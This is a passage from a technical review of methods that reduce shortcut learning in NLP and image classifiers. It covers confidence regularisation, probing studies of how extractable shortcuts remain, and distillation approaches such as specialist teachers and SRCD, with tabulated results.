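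The earlier illustration suggests why this can happen. Of its 100 question pairs, 90 supported the overlap shortcut and 10 contradicted it, and the teacher was always right. The next table adds two cases, one where the same weights are shuffled and one where all targets are flattened with an exponent of 0.9. Its last column gives the reduction in loss for a student that learns only the shortcut, as a share of the reduction for a student that also learns to recognise the exceptions.

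| Training targets | Log-odds of "duplicate" from overlap alone | Share of the loss reduction from the shortcut alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 2.20 | 53% |
| All flattened equally, exponent 0.9 | 1.71 | 59% |
| Flattened with shuffled weights | 0.35 | 64% |
| Flattened with the correct weights | 0.09 | 2% |

Shuffled weights make the student less confident in the shortcut, but they flatten the exceptions' targets just as strongly. The student therefore gains relatively less from learning what makes the exceptions different. Only the correct weights reverse this, because they keep the exceptions' targets sharp while flattening the rest.

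This doesn't explain why shuffling improved HANS scores. As with the original method, the student may be answering "entailment" less often. The paper doesn't split the HANS scores by correct answer, so this is hard to check. HANS is also an indirect test of LTGR, whose weights depend on individual words and not on the overlap between two sentences.

### Softening every example equally

RMC uses a different control, which flattens every target with the same exponent. The table compares this control with plain distillation, which uses the teacher's unflattened probabilities, and with the full method.

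| Student and challenge set | Ordinary training | Plain distillation | Uniform smoothing | RMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, HANS | 51.4 | 53.7 | 53.8 | 57.8 |
| Pruned BERT, HANS | 54.7 | 56.2 | 56.5 | 58.6 |
| MiniLM, FEVER-Symmetric version 1 | 53.4 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 58.0 |
| Pruned BERT, FEVER-Symmetric version 1 | 57.2 | 58.4 | 60.7 | 61.9 |

Uniform smoothing achieves less than half of RMC's gain on HANS but about three quarters of its gain on FEVER-Symmetric. The gap on FEVER-Symmetric is just over 1 point, or about 8 examples out of 712. For MiniLM on HANS, the gap is 4 points, which looks like good evidence for targeting.

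But the uniform control was probably much too mild. Du and colleagues used an exponent of 0.9 and describe this as the same level of regularisation as in RMC. It lowers a teacher probability of 0.95 only to 0.93, while RMC's lowest exponent on MNLI lowers it to 0.76. For RMC's exponents on MNLI to average 0.9, the average variance would have to be 80% of the way from the lowest to the highest. This is unlikely if most examples are easy, and the paper doesn't report the actual average. Some of RMC's advantage may therefore come from smoothing more, rather than from choosing better which examples to smooth. MiniLM's HANS scores also suggest this, because uniform smoothing scored only 0.1 points higher than plain distillation.

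Plain distillation is not a form of smoothing either, even though it uses soft targets. *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (Sultan, 2023) compared the two on four text-classification tasks. Label smoothing always lowered the models' confidence, while distillation mostly raised it, and students took on their teachers' confidence. The gains from plain distillation on HANS may therefore have little to do with lower confidence.

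RMC's experiments also include two methods that target hard examples without softening any labels. Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the model already predicts confidently. "Just train twice" gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong. With MiniLM, they scored 55.6% and 55.7% on HANS, about 2 points above uniform smoothing. On FEVER-Symmetric version 1, they scored 54.7% and 53.8%, both below uniform smoothing. So neither targeting hard examples nor softening labels is consistently more useful.

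The main evidence for targeting is LTGR's shuffled control, which keeps the amount of smoothing the same and changes only which examples receive it. The control used only one dataset and three runs, but shuffling turned a gain on MNLI-hard into a loss. Distillation and general smoothing seem able to raise HANS scores by 2 or 3 points on their own, so a gain of that size is weak evidence that a method has found the right examples. Accuracy on easy and hard pairs is a better check, because when the weights are right, the hard pairs should gain more than the easy ones lose, as they did with RMC.

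## What the trained model still encodes about the shortcut

Confidence regularisation seems to make the student rely less on a shortcut without removing it from the student's internal representations. Two groups examined these representations in BERT models trained this way, and in most of their tests the shortcut was easier to detect there than in ordinary BERT.

### How a probe measures a shortcut

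A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from another model's internal representation. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) took trained BERT models and removed the final layer, which chooses the label. They then trained a linear probe on the vector that this layer would have received, leaving the rest of BERT unchanged. If the probe can predict from the vector whether two sentences overlap, the vector must contain information about overlap.

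They probed for three properties:

- Overlap: every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise.
- Negation: the hypothesis or claim contains at least one of 27 negative words, such as "no", "never" or "nobody".

Half of the examples in each probing dataset had the property, so guessing would give 50%.

Accuracy hides how much data a probe needs, so Mendelson and Belinkov relied mainly on a measure called compression. The probe trains on the first 2% of the examples and predicts the property for the next 1%. It then trains on the first 3%, predicts the next 1.4%, and continues until it has covered the whole dataset. If the probe gives the right answer a probability of $p$, that prediction costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and 0.15 bits at $p = 0.9$. Compression compares the total with the cost of guessing:

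$$C = \frac{L_{\text{guessing}}}{L_{\text{probe}}}$$

Guessing takes 1 bit per example, so a compression of 3.2 means an average of 0.31 bits and a compression of 4.6 means 0.22. Higher compression means the probe can extract the shortcut more easily.

### What the probes found

The confidence-regularised students in this experiment used the shallow bias-only model from the follow-up paper by Utama and colleagues. The other methods compared were product of experts and a version of example reweighting that multiplies each example's loss by $(1-\beta)^\gamma$, usually with $\gamma = 2$. "Joint" means the bias-only model was trained together with the main model. The HANS columns give accuracy on the pairs where the premise does not imply the hypothesis, and all results are averages of five runs.

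| Method (bias-only model) | Overlap, compression | HANS lexical overlap | Subsequence, compression | HANS subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| BERT before training on MNLI | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary BERT | 3.2 ± 0.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 ± 0.3 | 6.5 |
| Confidence regularisation (shallow BERT) | 4.6 ± 0.5 | 53.2 | 4.3 ± 0.4 | 18.4 |
| Reweighting (shallow BERT) | 4.1 ± 0.1 | 57.1 | 3.9 ± 0.2 | 38.4 |
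| Reweighting (hand-made features, joint) | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 67.4 | 4.4 ± 0.5 | 28.4 |
| Reweighting (TinyBERT) | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 75.3 | 4.6 ± 0.4 | 45.9 |
| Reweighting (TinyBERT, joint) | 4.9 ± 0.3 | 74.0 | 4.7 ± 0.2 | 57.6 |
| Product of experts (hand-made features, joint) | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 65.3 | 4.2 ± 0.5 | 17.4 |
| Product of experts (TinyBERT) | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 63.5 | 3.9 ± 0.5 | 13.2 |
| Product of experts (TinyBERT, joint) | 4.2 ± 0.1 | 73.1 | 4.3 ± 0.2 | 27.2 |

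Ordinary training on MNLI already makes both shortcuts much easier to extract, and every debiasing method makes them easier still. The probe's accuracy on overlap rose from 88.8% for ordinary BERT to 92.3% for the confidence-regularised student. The student also did better than ordinary BERT on HANS, although it remained far below chance on the subsequence pairs.

Mendelson and Belinkov also make the stronger claim that the more a method improves a model's predictions, the easier it makes the shortcut to extract. The evidence across methods is weaker. They calculated seven correlations between compression and the gain on challenge data, one for each combination of dataset and shortcut. Six were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, and one was −0.26. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, and none is statistically significant at the 5% level. Better evidence comes from example reweighting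 alone, where the shortcuts became steadily easier to extract as they raised $\gamma$ from 1 to 4. They did not run a similar test for confidence regularisation, though they could have varied the strength of the flattening.

Extractability and robustness did not always change together under confidence regularisation. The next table includes SNLI, an older inference dataset with about 570,000 pairs. The challenge data are the same HANS pairs for overlap and subsequence, MNLI-hard for negation in MNLI, and FEVER-Symmetric for negation in FEVER. Each cell lists ordinary BERT first, then the student.

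| Dataset and shortcut | Compression | Accuracy on challenge data |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, overlap | 3.2 → 4.6 | 38.9 → 53.2 |
| MNLI, subsequence | 3.2 → 4.3 | 6.5 → 18.4 |
| MNLI, negation | 2.42 → 2.85 | 76.7 → 76.6 |
| SNLI, overlap | 4.6 → 4.2 | 48.4 → 62.0 |
| SNLI, subsequence | 5.4 → 4.4 | 2.4 → 14.9 |
| FEVER, negation | 2.97 → 3.03 | 56.0 → 56.2 |

When trained on SNLI, the student did better on HANS even though the shortcuts became slightly harder to extract. For negation in MNLI, the student's compression was the highest of any method, but accuracy on MNLI-hard did not improve. Mendelson and Belinkov take results like this as a sign that what a representation encodes can differ from what the model uses to predict.

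The SNLI exception may not be reliable. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, repeated the probes and found that confidence regularisation raised the compression for overlap on SNLI from 4.39 to 5.20. On MNLI, it made all three shortcuts more extractable than any other method they tested:

| Method | Overlap | Subsequence | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
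| Ordinary BERT | 3.29 | 3.21 | 2.44 |
| Example reweighting | 3.68 | 3.66 | 2.53 |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 3.82 | 2.47 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.34 | 4.03 | 2.70 |
| Their own method (DCT) | 2.79 | 2.76 | 1.88 |

Neither group probed a student trained by self-distillation alone, so the increase may come partly from distillation itself rather than from the flattening. Training time could also have contributed. Mendelson and Belinkov trained their confidence-regularised students for five passes over MNLI and the rival models for three, and Lyu and colleagues found that the extractability of shortcuts in ordinary BERT changes during training.

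### Whether the student uses what the probe finds

One explanation is that the student has to detect the shortcut to match its targets, which are softer where β is higher. The comparison with example reweighting is consistent with this. When both methods used the same kind of shallow bias-only model, confidence regularisation made overlap more extractable than reweighting did (4.6 compared with 4.1) but did worse on HANS.

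This can't be the whole explanation, because the rival methods also made shortcuts more accessible without setting lower targets. Detecting overlap might help any model that has learned to treat overlapping pairs differently, for example by relying more on word order. The mix of labels doesn't seem to explain the results either. Overlapping pairs are mostly entailments, so a probe could partly succeed by detecting the model's predicted label, but Mendelson and Belinkov saw the same trends when they probed each label separately.

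Alternatively, the probe may measure something the final layer does not use. Suppose overlap adds 2.20 to the log-odds of "duplicate" in one model and only 0.09 in another. If both models represent overlap equally clearly, a probe will find it equally easily in each, because the probe learns its own weights instead of using the final layer's. With three labels, the predicted probabilities depend on only two independent combinations of the 768 numbers in BERT-base's vector, so the vector can hold a lot of information that has no effect on the answer.

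Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can detect a property that a model did not need for its training task. They trained inference models on MNLI pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the label. A probe could still identify the tense of new sentences. For one older type of network, its accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on equally many ordinary pairs. Much of this information came from word vectors trained beforehand on other text. When the network started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

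These results show that a high probe score does not prove that a model uses a property. They don't explain why the score rose in the shortcut experiments, though. Ordinary BERT and the debiased models all started from the same pretrained weights, so the increase must have come from the later training. Mendelson and Belinkov did not run the direct test, which would be to erase the information about overlap from the student's vectors and check its predictions. If the student uses overlap to lower its confidence, its confidence should change, and if the final layer ignores overlap, the predictions should stay almost the same.

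They don't identify a mechanism. They conclude that current methods make predictions less dependent on a shortcut but are a poor way to obtain representations without it. They also argue that making the shortcut easier to extract need not be harmful, since information about negation may help a model generalise. To check whether debiased models encode more information of every kind, they probed for nine linguistic properties, such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural. On average, these became only slightly easier to extract. For tense, compression rose from 2.38 to 2.52.

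Lyu and colleagues interpret the results more critically, arguing that existing methods change how likely each label is given the shortcut but do not replace the shortcut with better features. They say this is why such methods lose ordinary accuracy. This explanation fits confidence regularisation poorly, because the method lost no accuracy on MNLI in the first experiment by Utama and colleagues.

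Lyu and colleagues' own method, DCT, changes the representation directly. It brings together examples that share a label but differ in their shortcut features, and pushes apart examples with similar shortcut features but different labels. The first kind of example comes from training pairs that a bias-only model gets confidently wrong. DCT made all three shortcuts less extractable than in ordinary BERT, and they report that it also beat the rival methods on challenge data. A model can therefore become more robust without making shortcuts more accessible. But DCT did not erase the shortcuts, since a probe could still recognise overlap 85% of the time.

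Du and colleagues used integrated gradients to see which words influenced predictions on individual examples in their LTGR experiments. In one example, the premise describes a lot that "had been vacant" and the hypothesis is "the lot had been vacant". The ordinary model relied only on words in the hypothesis, while the LTGR student used both sentences. On other examples, the student still weighted shortcut words heavily. This suggests that the student still uses some of the information that probes find, but we can't tell how much of the shortcut remains because the paper doesn't report how often this happened. Du and colleagues propose building more prior knowledge into the model, because changing the targets alone did not solve the problem.

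### A teacher that has not seen the shortcut

Two recent methods for images change what the teacher provides. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) trains a "specialist teacher" on a small set of images without the shortcut, usually 20% of the data. The student trains on the remaining images, which contain the shortcut.

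Small classifiers attached to the layers of the teacher and student predict the disease from each layer's output. The student learns from the correct labels and by matching the teacher's probabilities at the intermediate layers and the final output. The loss has no shortcut weight and does not flatten the teacher's probabilities.

Boland and colleagues intervened inside the network because different shortcuts caused overconfidence at different depths. When the shortcut was faint noise added across the whole image, even the earliest layers became overconfident. When it was a small square, mainly the later layers did.

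The next table shows their results for detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. In the student's training data, the shortcut always matched the diagnosis. The sensitivity gap is the percentage-point difference between the shares of sick patients detected when the shortcut points to the right answer and when it points to the wrong one. AUC is the probability that a sick patient gets a higher score than a healthy one, and guessing gives 0.5. Each cell lists the results for noise, a square in a fixed place, and a square in a random place.

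| Training | Sensitivity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no shortcut in the data | 13.1 / 2.0 / 1.5 | 0.709 / 0.755 / 0.752 |
| Ordinary, with the shortcut | 100.0 / 100.0 / 99.1 | 0.489 / 0.533 / 0.554 |
| Specialist teacher, final output only | 83.1 / 66.2 / 42.4 | 0.606 / 0.640 / 0.684 |
| Specialist teacher, intermediate layers too | 37.7 / 7.9 / 3.5 | 0.689 / 0.747 / 0.761 |
| Low confidence at intermediate layers, no teacher | 35.1 / 10.9 / 14.0 | 0.635 / 0.677 / 0.673 |

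Matching only the final output left a large gap, even though the teacher had never trained on the shortcut. Matching the intermediate layers as well nearly closed it for both kinds of square. This is a reason to doubt that better output probabilities alone would stop a student from using a shortcut. However, the experiment used image networks, and its shortcuts were much more reliable than those in MNLI.

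The last row is a baseline that Boland and colleagues call "confidence regularization", but it differs from the 2020 method of Utama and colleagues. It has no teacher or β, and it pushes the predictions at intermediate layers towards equal probabilities for every image. The paper does not test the 2020 method, which would have worked poorly here because a shortcut that is always right would give almost every example a β near 1 and a nearly flat target.

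The specialist teacher's main drawback is that it needs clean data. On a dataset of skin images, a teacher trained on only 56 images reduced the student's reliance on the shortcut considerably, but more data improved the results. The student did worse when noise or a fixed square appeared in just 5% of the teacher's images of sick patients. The classifiers inside the network predict the disease, not the shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show whether the student still encodes the square.

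### A teacher for where the model looks

*Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses shortcuts in image classes with few training examples. If nearly all the pictures of speedboats show the sea, a model can learn to recognise the water instead of the boat. The paper's method, SRCD, uses class activation maps, which show how much each region of an image contributes to the score for a class.

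SRCD needs no separate teacher network. For an image from a rare class, it takes the common classes that the model considers most likely and computes their maps for the same image. It then averages these maps, giving more weight to those that are smooth and concentrated in a small area. The result $M_T$ serves as the teacher for the rare class's own map $M_y$, through the loss

$$L = \frac{100}{n_y}\,\lVert M_y - M_T\rVert^2$$

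where $n_y$ is the number of training images in the class. A class with 10 images therefore gets a weight of 10. The method assumes that common classes have taught the model to look at objects, because their training images have more varied backgrounds.

Wan and colleagues prove that under an idealised form of this training, the share of the map that falls on the background moves steadily towards the teacher's share. If the rare class starts at 60% and the teacher at 20%, the rare class's share falls towards 20%. By the same proof, training would make the problem worse if the teacher's share were the higher of the two.

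Adding SRCD to five existing methods on ImageNet-LT, a version of the ImageNet dataset with many rare classes, raised accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 training images by 1.4 to 3.8 points and overall accuracy by 0.2 to 1.3. On two smaller datasets, SRCD improved 36 of 42 results and lowered the other six by up to 1.6 points. With one of the five methods, weighting the maps by both smoothness and concentration raised overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 54.7% to 56.0%, but weighting them by only one of the two lowered it to 54.0% or below.

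These gains are not direct evidence that the model relies less on shortcuts. The test sets contain equal numbers of images per class, but Wan and colleagues assume that the images within each class resemble the training images. A speedboat would still usually be on the water, so recognising the water would still help. Wan and colleagues also compare the maps with those of a model trained on balanced data, and acknowledge that differences can have causes other than shortcuts. These experiments compare SRCD with methods for rare classes, and the paper does not compare it with confidence regularisation.
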